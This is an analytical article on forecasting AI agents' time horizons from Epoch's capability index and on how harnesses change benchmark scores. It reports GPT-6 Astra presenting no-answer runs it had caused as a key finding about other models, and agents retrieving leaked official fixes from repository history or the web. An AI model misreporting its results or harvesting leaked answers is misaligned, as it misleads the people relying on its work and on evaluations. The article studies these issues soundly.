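Epoch AI fixes the index's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives a model an index value only if the model has scores on at least four benchmarks. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, the index uses the highest, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations.

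### From the index to hours

Ho and colleagues then fitted a line from ability to METR's time horizon, in minutes:

ln(horizon) = 3.69 · ability − 4.58

For GPT-5 this gives about 180 minutes, and METR's current figure is 203 minutes. The line was fitted to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variance in log horizon (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75.

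SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so forecasts based on it were less accurate than predicting the average horizon for every model. This is surprising because the benchmark is so similar to METR's own tasks. Some companies may train harder for this kind of coding than others, which could explain the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its index value, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

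When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points on the public scale corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which would double the horizon every 130 days. That is almost exactly METR's rate since 2023, but the agreement is unsurprising because both figures come largely from the same models.

### Estimates against measurements

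In December 2025 Epoch used such a line to estimate the time horizons of three new models. The first three estimates in the table below are Epoch's, as given in a news report by Mordi, which puts the line's R² at 0.92. The two February estimates are from an independent forecaster, who added four newer benchmarks to the index, fitted a line to eight recent models and then adjusted the results by judgment. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) used an index built from companies' published scores. The last two estimates are from *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch.

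| Model | Basis of the estimate | Estimated horizon | METR's measurement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Epoch's line, December 2025 | 4.9 h | 3.7 h (2.3 to 6.5) |
| GPT-5.2 | Epoch's line, December 2025 | 3.5 h | 5.9 h (3.2 to 14.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Epoch's line, December 2025 | 2.6 h | 4.9 h (2.7 to 10.7) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Adjusted line, February 2026 | 8.25 h | 5.8 h (3.2 to 14.3) |
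| Claude Opus 4.6 | Adjusted line, February 2026 | 8.7 h | 12.0 h (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Donahue, April 2026 | 16 h | Above 16 h, no exact figure |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's index | 40.3 h | Above 16 h, no exact figure |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic's index | 18.8 h | None |

The five estimates that can be checked were off by factors of 1.3 to 1.9. Epoch's line also ranked Gemini 3 Pro first of its three models, but METR ranked it last.

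Some of the error comes from METR's measurements. Four of the five estimates fall inside METR's intervals, and the fifth, for Claude Opus 4.5, falls outside by only a few minutes. METR has also revised its central figures. Its first figure for GPT-5.3-Codex, before the March correction, was about 6.5 hours, according to Aigazine.

### What an R² of 0.92 allows

A line with an R² of 0.92 should be expected to produce misses of this size. Donahue lists 19 models with METR horizons from 4 minutes to 12 hours, and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of those horizons is 1.67. If the horizons of Epoch's models were spread about as widely, the 8% of variance that its line left unexplained would give a typical error of √0.08 × 1.67, or 0.47, in the logarithm, which is a factor of 1.6 in the horizon itself. If the errors in the logarithm were normally distributed, about one estimate in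 seven would be wrong by more than a factor of two.

Rankings of models with similar estimates are even less reliable, because both estimates contain an error. The typical error in the gap between two models is √2 × 0.47, or 0.67. Epoch's estimates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 differed by a factor of 1.4, or 0.34 in natural logarithms, so there was roughly a 30% chance that the true order was reversed.

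The R² is high mainly because the horizons cover a wide range. On Donahue's 19 models, release date predicts log horizon nearly as well as his index does, with straight-line fits giving an R² of 0.93 for release date and 0.95 for the index. Release date is a good guide only for models that were among the best of their time, as nearly all of these were.

Unlike release date, a capability index can show that a model is ahead of the trend. The trend line based on release dates gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of about 9 hours, while Donahue's index gave about 16 hours. METR then placed the model above 16 hours.

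How far above is unclear. The consultant's estimate for the same model was 2.5 times Donahue's, although both lines fit their data closely (R² was 0.977 for Donahue's and above 0.99 for the consultant's). Donahue also fitted other curves to all 19 models, and the resulting estimates ranged from 7.7 to 27 hours. METR could not settle the question because only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. The consultant suggests comparing 80% horizons, which METR's tasks can still measure. The consultant's estimate of the 80% horizon was 5.5 hours, about twice Donahue's.

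Epoch's rule of thumb has held up fairly well since. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, 16 points above GPT-5. Under the rule, that is 3.2 doublings of GPT-5's 3.4-hour time horizon, or about 31 hours, which is not far short of the work week given in press reports of METR's November update.

The order of the leading models is harder to predict, partly because it depends on which benchmarks the index includes. GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but 3 points behind it on Epoch's software engineering index. Most, but not all, of METR's tasks involve software, so a forecaster could defend either ranking.

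### Selective reporting and refitting

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may selectively report scores that make a model look good. To reduce this problem, it runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. Those results take time, but the estimate is most useful on release day, when the developer's own scores may be the only ones available. GPT-5.3-Codex had five published scores in Donahue's data, while GPT-4o had 43.

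Inflated scores are part of this. Donahue cites his earlier work, in which companies' figures were 1.13 percentage points too high on average. He also found that an index built from companies' scores differs by 6 to 11 points from one built from outside tests. Based on his line relating the index to time horizon, mixing the two could change an estimate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

The choice of benchmarks may matter more. In February, Anthropic and OpenAI had published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on largely different tests, and the forecaster had scores for both models only on Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better on that test, but Claude Opus 4.6 got a much higher time horizon estimate, mostly because of its result on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that few models had done well on. Because the forecaster suspected that Anthropic had chosen benchmarks that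 favored its model, they cut the estimate to 8.7 hours. METR's figure was 12 hours, so the cut was probably too large.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. When the forecaster refitted the index, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-bench Pro rose. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on the index, although neither model had a new score. METR published its measurements of both models on the same day, and Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5.3-Codex's.

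A benchmark's estimated difficulty can shift this much when only a few models have scored well on it, and converting ability to hours magnifies the shift. On Ho and colleagues' scale, where GPT-5 and o3 are only 0.14 apart, lowering a model's ability by 0.1 cuts its estimated horizon by 31%.

Even without new data, the uncertainty in an index value is large when converted to hours. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 5 points per doubling, that interval alone would turn the December estimate of 4.9 hours into a range from 3.5 to 9 hours.

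Anthropic's version of the index uses the same method, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It therefore depends less on what companies choose to publish, but outsiders can't check it, and the consultant had to read the values off a chart. Anthropic warns that few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Claude Mythos Preview's ability precisely, so the 40.3-hour estimate is uncertain because of both the index value and the extrapolation from index to horizon.

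### Agent benchmarks inside the index

The ECI reflects the harness a model runs in as well as the model itself. Its inputs include coding and agentic benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues note that the scores they took from outside sources generally came from different harnesses. Because the index keeps each model's best result, a company that builds a better harness for one of these benchmarks can raise its model's ECI, and with it the estimated time horizon, without changing the model. The method also treats each benchmark as separate evidence, so several similar coding benchmarks would count several times.

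This isn't a problem for someone who only wants a good estimate, because scores on agent tasks should help predict scores on other agent tasks. But it makes the index-to-horizon fit weaker evidence that agent performance can be predicted from the model alone. GPQA Diamond provides cleaner evidence, because its science questions don't require an agent. It reached an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the index, so much of the relationship seems to hold without agent benchmarks, at least across several generations of models.

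### The index leaders on Epoch's own work

Epoch has also tested leading models on work its staff do regularly. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the models' work against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, and Epoch would consider a task safe to automate only if a model met all of them.

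The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

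The November round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then led the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the round met the employee standard.

These results are consistent with the fit between the index and METR's horizons, because in the October round the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, which resembles METR's tasks, than on work that called for judgment. But they do mean that a forecaster can apply an estimate of 31 hours for GPT-6 Astra only to tasks like METR's, and not to a researcher's week of work. The test is also somewhat harder than a random sample of Epoch's work would be. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

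## How a harness changes what the same model scores

A developer who changes only the harness can raise a model's score in three ways: by fixing a defect that was hiding what the model can do, by spending more compute on each task, or by building in knowledge of the benchmark. For the `kernS` bug, the developer could stop the harness from losing a correct patch, allow five attempts instead of one, or write a prompt that names the file to change.

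The usefulness of a harness gain for forecasting depends on its source. Fixing a defect gives a one-time gain. Extra compute costs money on every task, and knowledge of one benchmark doesn't help with other work. Many harness changes combine these effects, even in experiments that alter only one part of the harness.

### What the model sees

The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. When a run's history outgrows it, the harness has to stop the run or leave something out. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared these options on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using one harness and one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The control version kept the full history and ended the run when it no longer fitted. The other version began shortening old command outputs once the window was half full. It kept the four newest outputs whole and cut the middle out of older ones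 that exceeded a length limit, which halved each time an output's age doubled.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved with full history | Solved with shortening | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | +17.2 (10.7 to 23.7) |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | +6.5 (0.6 to 13.0) |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | −0.6 (−5.9 to 4.7) |

With plenty of room in its context window, the model solved about 102 tasks. It solved 59 fewer with the smallest window, and shortening recovered 29 of those. Lewis ran the three windows at different times, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within them. Three other models, tested only at the smallest window, solved 9, 22 and 31 more tasks with shortening.

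Part of the gain came from extra compute. At the smallest window, runs with shortening could continue where the control runs had to stop, and they used about twice as many model calls and prompt tokens. The new version also included a detector for repeated failures and safeguards against badly formed commands. The detector probably contributed little, since it found a stall in only 31 of the 169 runs. The safeguards changed commands in 117 runs and may have mattered more. Lewis ran each version once per task and did not test the parts separately.

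A window of 20,480 tokens is very small by current standards, and many harnesses shorten or summarise the history instead of ending the run when the window fills. The 17-point gain is therefore a poor estimate of how much better context management would help a leading agent on SWE-bench Verified. It is more relevant to tasks that take days, which can fill much larger windows.

How a harness shortens text also affects the score. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) compared methods of shortening code files, giving each method the same files and the same space. With the compression program LLMLingua-2, the share of issues solved was 7.3 points lower than with the paper's own method when the program deleted individual tokens, but only 3.0 points lower when it deleted whole lines. Keeping lines intact helped mostly because more patches could still be applied. A model that has seen an altered line will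 presumably copy it into its edit, which then doesn't match the real file.

A harness can sometimes raise a model's score by giving it more context. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had one language model repeatedly rewrite the harness of another. On WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks, the rewritten harness raised the score by 9 points on 117 tasks not used in the rewriting. The gain came from showing the agent two pages of its history instead of one.

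### Editing files and calling tools

Most coding harnesses let the model edit a file by quoting the old text and supplying the new. According to *SWE-Edit* (2026), this requires little generated text for small changes but fails if the quoted whitespace doesn't match the file. Rewriting the whole file is more robust, but it requires more generated text and is error-prone when the file is long. A harness can also accept line numbers, but if the file has changed since the model read it, the edit may land in the wrong place. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) simulated files changing in this way and found that edits quoting the surrounding code either worked or produced an error, and never silently changed the wrong lines. This matters because an error uses up only a step, while an unnoticed wrong edit can make the agent fail the task.

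*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the reading and editing tools in SWE-agent. With the new tools, the model names a function or class, and the harness finds it from the program's syntax. The editing tool rejects any change that would leave the file with a syntax error. The table shows the resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Text tools | Syntax-based tools | Change in input tokens |
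|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | −19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | −32% |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | +41% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 61.2% | 66.2% | −12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | −17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | −38% |

GPT-5-nano submitted an empty patch on 233 of the 500 tasks with the text tools and on 36 with the new tools. Qwen3-8B also made fewer editing errors with the new tools but did not solve more tasks, so faulty edits were not its main problem.

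The smaller gains in score could be chance, though the savings in tokens are easier to see. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) estimates that a comparison of two harnesses on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. By that standard, only GPT-5-nano's gain is clear, and Qwen3-Coder's is borderline.

The effects of individual harness parts don't add up. When Kim and colleagues removed the new reading tool but kept the new editing tool, Qwen3-32B resolved only 8.2% of tasks, well below its score with the original text tools. They attribute this to a mismatch between the tools and the agent's prompts, which were still written as if it could look up code by name.

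A harness can also reject an otherwise valid tool call. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, first measured a score of 42% on SWE-bench Verified for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with a published score of 62%. The model uses reserved tokens to separate its reasoning from its tool calls, and it occasionally put one in the wrong place. The software serving the model then treated the misplaced token as part of the tool's name, so the harness rejected the call. In one run, this happened when the model tried to read part of a file. In its next message, the model attributed the failure to its choice of tool name. Its second try also failed, and it moved on to a search without reading those lines.

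Gupta and colleagues changed the software to report malformed output as an error, so that the harness could ask the model again. The parsing errors disappeared, and the score rose to 64.6%.

### Collecting the answer

The largest effect came from changing how the agent submitted its work. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) ran GLM 5.1 on 350 coding tasks in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and connected it to the evaluation program through two adapters. With the basic adapter, the model had to write its patch as text, including exact line numbers and surrounding code, and a small slip such as a missing final line break could make the patch unusable. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the software generated the patch from those edits.

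The resolve rate rose from 19.3% to 71.2%, averaged over three runs of each version. The share of patches that could not be applied fell from 69.1% to less than 1.5%. A bad interface can lower a capable model's score this much, but the difference is not typical of two working harnesses.

Tian and colleagues give a simple formula for the ceiling on such repairs:

score = delivery rate × average quality of delivered work

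The delivery rate is the share of tasks on which the agent submits something the evaluation program can use. A repair that changes only this rate can raise it to at most 100%, where the score equals the average quality of the usable submissions. With the basic adapter, about 31% of GLM 5.1's patches could be applied, and about 62% of those solved the task, so such a repair could raise the score to at most about 62%.

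The ceiling assumes that the missing answers would have been as good as the delivered ones. The actual score was 9 points above that ceiling, so quality must have changed as well. The patches that could not be applied may have contained better fixes on average, or editing the files directly may have helped the model find better ones.

Tian and colleagues found a clearer limit with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on a travel-planning benchmark. Rewriting the harness raised the share of tasks on which the model delivered a plan from 59% to 88%, and the score from 0.16 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on tasks where the model delivered a plan with both the old and new harness, the average score rose by only 0.01 to 0.02. Many runs that had got stuck in loops now ended in a poor plan, and the share of runs that ended this way grew from 10% to 28%.

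A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, already delivered a plan 97% of the time, so better delivery could add almost nothing to its score. The new harness still raised the score, mainly by improving the plans, but even then about a quarter of the model's runs failed because of a poor plan. Training the model on its own successful runs cut that share to 5–7%.

Defects can also distort comparisons between harnesses. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three harnesses on questions that require web searches and file reading. A software fault crashed some runs with Anthropic's models, mostly in the two more elaborate harnesses. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst harnesses were 14 points apart when crashes counted as wrong answers and 28 points apart when the affected runs were excluded. The larger figure is probably closer to the harnesses' real effect, though it could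 be too high if the crashes were more common on difficult questions.

### Choosing among several attempts

A harness can run the model twice on the same task and submit one of the two patches. This helps only if it can tell which is better, and it can't use the benchmark's hidden tests to decide. Let *a* be the chance that it picks the right patch when exactly one of them is correct. If the attempts are independent and *a* is the same for every task, then

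score = pass@1 + (2*a* − 1) · (pass@2 − pass@1)

If the harness chooses between the two attempts at random, *a* is one half and the second attempt doesn't raise the score. If it always chooses correctly, the score rises to pass@2. If it chooses correctly three times in four, it gets half of the possible gain.

In Gupta and colleagues' results, the most a harness could gain by choosing the better of two runs varies widely. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass@1 of 80.8% and a pass@2 of 82.5%, so a perfect choice would add less than 2 points. The small open model gpt-oss-20b could gain almost 9 points, from 59.8% to 68.5%. On Deep-SWE, a benchmark that requires larger repairs, Claude Opus 4.8 could gain 14 points, from 61.3% to 75.7%. Each of these gains would require two full runs per task.

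### Time, tokens and the machine

Benchmarks usually limit how long an agent can work and what machine it can use. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts the isolated workspace and its processor, memory and time limits as part of the harness. These limits can determine whether an agent finishes a task on Terminal-Bench 2.0, because the benchmark's tasks include training models and compiling large programs.

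Gupta and colleagues ran 13 models on this benchmark with its usual time and memory limits, then again without them. Every model's score rose, by 0.7 to 11.9 points and by 5.6 on average. Most of the gains came from a few tasks that had repeatedly timed out. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so a model gains 5.6 points if five of them go from always failing to always passing. Both limits were removed at once, so the results don't separate the effect of time from that of memory.

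The limits affected some models much more than others. GPT-5.2 scored 62.7% with the limits and 74.6% without them, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.6% and 66.3%. The two models were nearly level under the limits but about 8 points apart without them. Gupta and colleagues note that the Qwen developers report results without the limits while the other companies report them with the limits, so published scores can mix the two conditions.

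A slow machine leaves the agent less time to work, even under identical limits. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents on 144 tasks and found that running tools and starting up took 55 to 60% of the total time. If a machine did this work at half the speed, a run would take almost 1.6 times as long. Gupta and colleagues also found that delays from the model provider used up the time limit, as did slow downloads when several tasks shared one machine.

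Memory limits can cause less predictable failures. *AgentCgroup* measured peak memory use of up to 15.4 times the average, and use varied by a factor of 1.8 between runs of the same task. A limit well above average use could still stop an agent during a large test, and the same agent might stay under the limit on the next attempt.

Longer runs also cost more, and the cost often grows faster than the number of steps because a simple harness resends the whole history to the model each time. Suppose the fixed instructions take 3,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000 more. A run of 40 steps then sends about 0.9 million tokens, while a run of 80 steps sends about 3.5 million. Providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed, and shortening the history also reduces the bill. At Lewis's smallest window, the number of model calls doubled but the average prompt grew by only about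 7%.

The cost of running a harness also depends on the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* finds that, on the same tasks, the most expensive harness costs less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. A harness that sends little text per step can still use the most tokens if the model takes more steps. A score gain from extra compute is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the runs cost.

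### Knowledge of the benchmark

Some harness changes raise a score by helping the agent find the benchmark's answers. The public task environments for SWE-bench Pro include project history from after the bug was reported, and an agent can sometimes find the official fix there. When Gupta and colleagues removed this later history, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6%. The scores of ten of the 13 closed models changed by at most slightly more than a point, mostly because those models rarely looked for the fix in the history.

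A harness can encourage a model to look through file history that contains leaked fixes. Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to check a file's history before editing it, which sounds like good practice. With the later history available, its score rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. With neither that history nor the instruction, it scored 49.7%. The researchers attribute about 23 points of the 66.8% to leaked fixes, so someone who saw only the two higher scores would badly overestimate the value of the instruction.

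Zheng and colleagues found the same leak in many of their own tasks. Removing it lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points, and none of the eight models they tested scored higher without it. They removed the later history before their main experiments.

A developer can also fit a harness to a benchmark by adjusting it until the score improves. Zheng and colleagues included Meta-Harness, a method that does this automatically, and let it use results from the same tasks they later scored it on. It raised the original harness's score by 2.8 to 6.6 points, depending on the model, but they warn that comparing it with harnesses that had no such feedback is unfair.

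Tian and colleagues reduced this problem by making all their changes to the harness on 48 travel-planning tasks and testing the result on 72 others. The small model gained about as much on the new tasks (0.13) as on the old ones (0.14), so memorised details of particular tasks can't explain much of the improvement. The new harness might still suit this benchmark's rules and scoring better than other planning work, and only a test on a different benchmark could show whether it does.

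## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

Developers usually have to choose between whole harnesses, not between versions of one part. In 2026 many research groups ran the same model in several harnesses on the same tasks. Some found almost no change in the success rate, and others found changes of 20 to 35 percentage points. Chance explains a little of this disagreement, because an agent's score varies from run to run even with the same model and harness.

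### Run-to-run noise

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between identical runs. They tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, which control how random the choice of each token is. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, or 60,000 attempts in all. Within each combination, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points.

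Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose its most probable token, did not remove the noise, because the computation has small rounding differences. On one task from Django, a Python web framework, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero matched for the first 93 tokens. Then one run wrote "Let me search", searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The other wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory and solved the task.

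The researchers calculate that detecting a true gain of 5 points takes two runs of each agent, while a gain of 2 points takes about nine and a gain of 1 point takes 36.

A simple formula gives the noise in comparisons on fewer tasks. Suppose two runs on the same *N* tasks disagree on a fraction *d* of them, and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run. Then

standard error of the difference in scores = √(*d* / *N*)

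On hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, two runs of an unchanged agent typically disagree on 13% of the tasks. At that rate, the difference between two runs' scores has a standard error of 5.1 points with 50 tasks and 1.7 points with 445. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so one run of each harness on 50 tasks can barely distinguish a 10-point gain from no gain.

### Studies that found little change

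The 13% comes from *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a Shandong University study that compared every harness difference with the variation between reruns. The study ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. All seven attempted the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks estimated to take more than an hour, and four also attempted 445 easier ones. The agents had no internet access. In early trials with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs downloaded the official fix.

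Claude Code sends the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent the least. On the larger set of tasks, averaged over four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Eight of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses on a single model ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Changing the harness reversed the result on 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as a rerun, while changing the model reversed it on 26%.

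The reruns also prevented a false finding. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap in that run alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

There were two clear exceptions, both involving OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. This model often reached the maximum length for a single response. When that happened, Claude Code prompted it to continue but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could be chance.

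With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but by less than 2 on the larger set. The lead appeared in both runs, and nobody has explained it. The researchers made 21 such comparisons on the hard tasks, so the largest gap is probably partly due to chance.

Models may have seen the answers to SWE-bench tasks in training, which could hide differences between harnesses. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) reduced this risk by using private company code and programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended. The study ran 80 tasks twice in each harness. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's own harness and 50.0% in deepagents, which works with models from any company. The difference was −1.25 points (95% interval −10.0 to 7.5). GPT-5.5 did 1.25 points better in OpenAI's harness than in deepagents (95% interval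 −4.4 to 6.9).

These intervals are wide enough to include differences that would matter to a buyer. The average for Claude Opus 4.8 also combines a 9.0-point deficit for Anthropic's harness on the 61 tasks from company code with a 23.7-point lead on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the result needs a new test, but a difference this large between the two kinds of task would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.003). With equal numbers of each kind, Anthropic's harness would have been about 7 points ahead.

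Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran each agent once on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark similar to Terminal-Bench. The OpenCode and OpenHands harnesses both scored 50% with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 46% with MiniMax M2.5. A third harness, Goose, scored 48% and 38%. The largest difference between harnesses using the same model was 8 points, with an interval from 0 to 18.

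METR compared the time horizons of models run in different harnesses. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop built by METR. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before each step. METR then recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

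METR worried that a budget of 8 million tokens might be too small for Claude Code, but a run with 32 million gave almost the same horizon. It is more likely that the companies' harnesses did not outperform METR's because they are designed for a user who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. The comparison also makes it less likely that METR's choice of harness made its published horizons much too short, at least for these two models.

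In a study called HarnessTax, researchers at Berkeley ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and a minimal harness called Pi, with three attempts at each of 60 tasks (*Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026). Dickson (2026) reports in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* that changing the harness moved success rates by only a few points. Half of the tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, where the best pairing of model and harness succeeded in 97.8% of attempts, so a better harness could hardly have helped that model there.

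A model does not always perform best in its own company's harness. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares five companies' harnesses with Inspect, a general evaluation framework, on 570 cases with three attempts each. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its company's harness than in Inspect, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower. The differences for Claude, GPT and Qwen were not clearly distinguishable from zero.

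### Equal scores on different tasks

A model may solve different tasks in two harnesses even when its scores are the same. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) reports that a Qwen model solved almost the same number of tasks, out of 413, in DeepSeek's harness and in SWE-agent, but solved dozens in each that it missed in the other. If a rerun changes 13% of results, two runs in one harness would differ on about 54 tasks, so dozens of differences are not good evidence that each harness has its own strengths.

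In *Pairing Matters* (2026), the small model GLM-4.7-F solved 62 tasks in at least one of six harnesses but only 15 in all six. The same caution applies here, because an inconsistent agent would also show a gap of this kind across six attempts in a single harness.

The Shandong researchers tested whether particular harnesses are consistently better at particular tasks. They took hard tasks on which two harnesses had different results in both of two runs with the Qwen models. The same harness won both times on five tasks, and the winner changed on seven. When they compared two models instead, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 tasks. These samples are small, but the results suggest that models have stable strengths on particular tasks and that these three harnesses mostly do not.

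### Studies that found large changes

Zheng and colleagues ran their main comparison three times on 350 coding tasks. Most of the harnesses were general assistants that people also use for jobs such as email and web browsing. The table gives the resolve rate and the total cost of one run. It leaves out Meta-Harness, which had used results from the same tasks.

| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
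|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% ($389) | 62.8% ($104) | 81.7% ($36) |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% ($338) | 60.9% ($87) | 79.8% ($50) |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% ($391) | 58.3% ($69) | 76.1% ($99) |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% ($513) | 56.8% ($91) | 76.5% ($41) |
| nanobot | 68.7% ($525) | 52.5% ($175) | 79.6% ($78) |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% ($86) | 38.5% ($39) | 71.5% ($12) |

The best and worst harnesses were 10.2 points apart with GLM 5.1, 24.3 with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GenericAgent, whose developers designed it to save tokens, was both the cheapest and the least successful with every model. Without it, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points. If the noise was similar to what Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the best and worst of five equally good harnesses would have been about 2.4 points apart, so some of the remaining differences are probably real.

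Changing the model mattered more than changing the harness. Within a single harness, the best and worst of the three models were 18 to 33 points apart. An earlier version of the paper, which people still quote, reported largest gaps of 27.4 points across five harnesses and 29.4 points across nine models.

*DeltaScience* (2026) reports a case in which changing the harness affected the score more than changing the model. The benchmark has 65 private research tasks, such as reconstructing the boundary of a fusion plasma, and each agent attempted each task five times. The model HY4 scored 38.3 out of 100 in DeepSeek's harness and 27.3 in another, CodeBuddy, a difference of 11.0 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.4). Changing the model within one harness moved the score by only 5.1 to 6.0 points.

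Timeouts explain a small part of the 11-point gap. They ended 14.9% of HY4's runs in CodeBuddy and 6.2% in DeepSeek's harness, and each timed-out run scored zero. Among the runs that finished, the gap was 8.6 points. HY4 also scored zero in CodeBuddy on all 11 tasks that required specialised chemistry tools, which accounts for about 2 of the 11 points. It did better in DeepSeek's harness on the three other types of task too, so the gap doesn't come from a single fault.

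The comparison with models is weaker than it sounds because it sets one pair of harnesses against a few pairs of models that happened to be close in ability. HY4, for example, replaced its smaller version, HY4 Flash. Switching to a much stronger model in CodeBuddy could easily have made a difference of more than 11 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues' noise study contains a larger harness effect, and with ten runs per agent, it is far too large to be chance. Devstral-2, a model built for coding agents, solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in the researchers' own minimal harness but only 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a research harness with more features. At temperature zero, giving Devstral-2 five attempts instead of one raised its chance of solving a task in R2E-Gym by 24.9 points, to about 60%. It could evidently solve many of the tasks in that harness, but not reliably. This is consistent with a mismatch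 between the model and the harness's tools, though Bjarnason and colleagues did not test for one.

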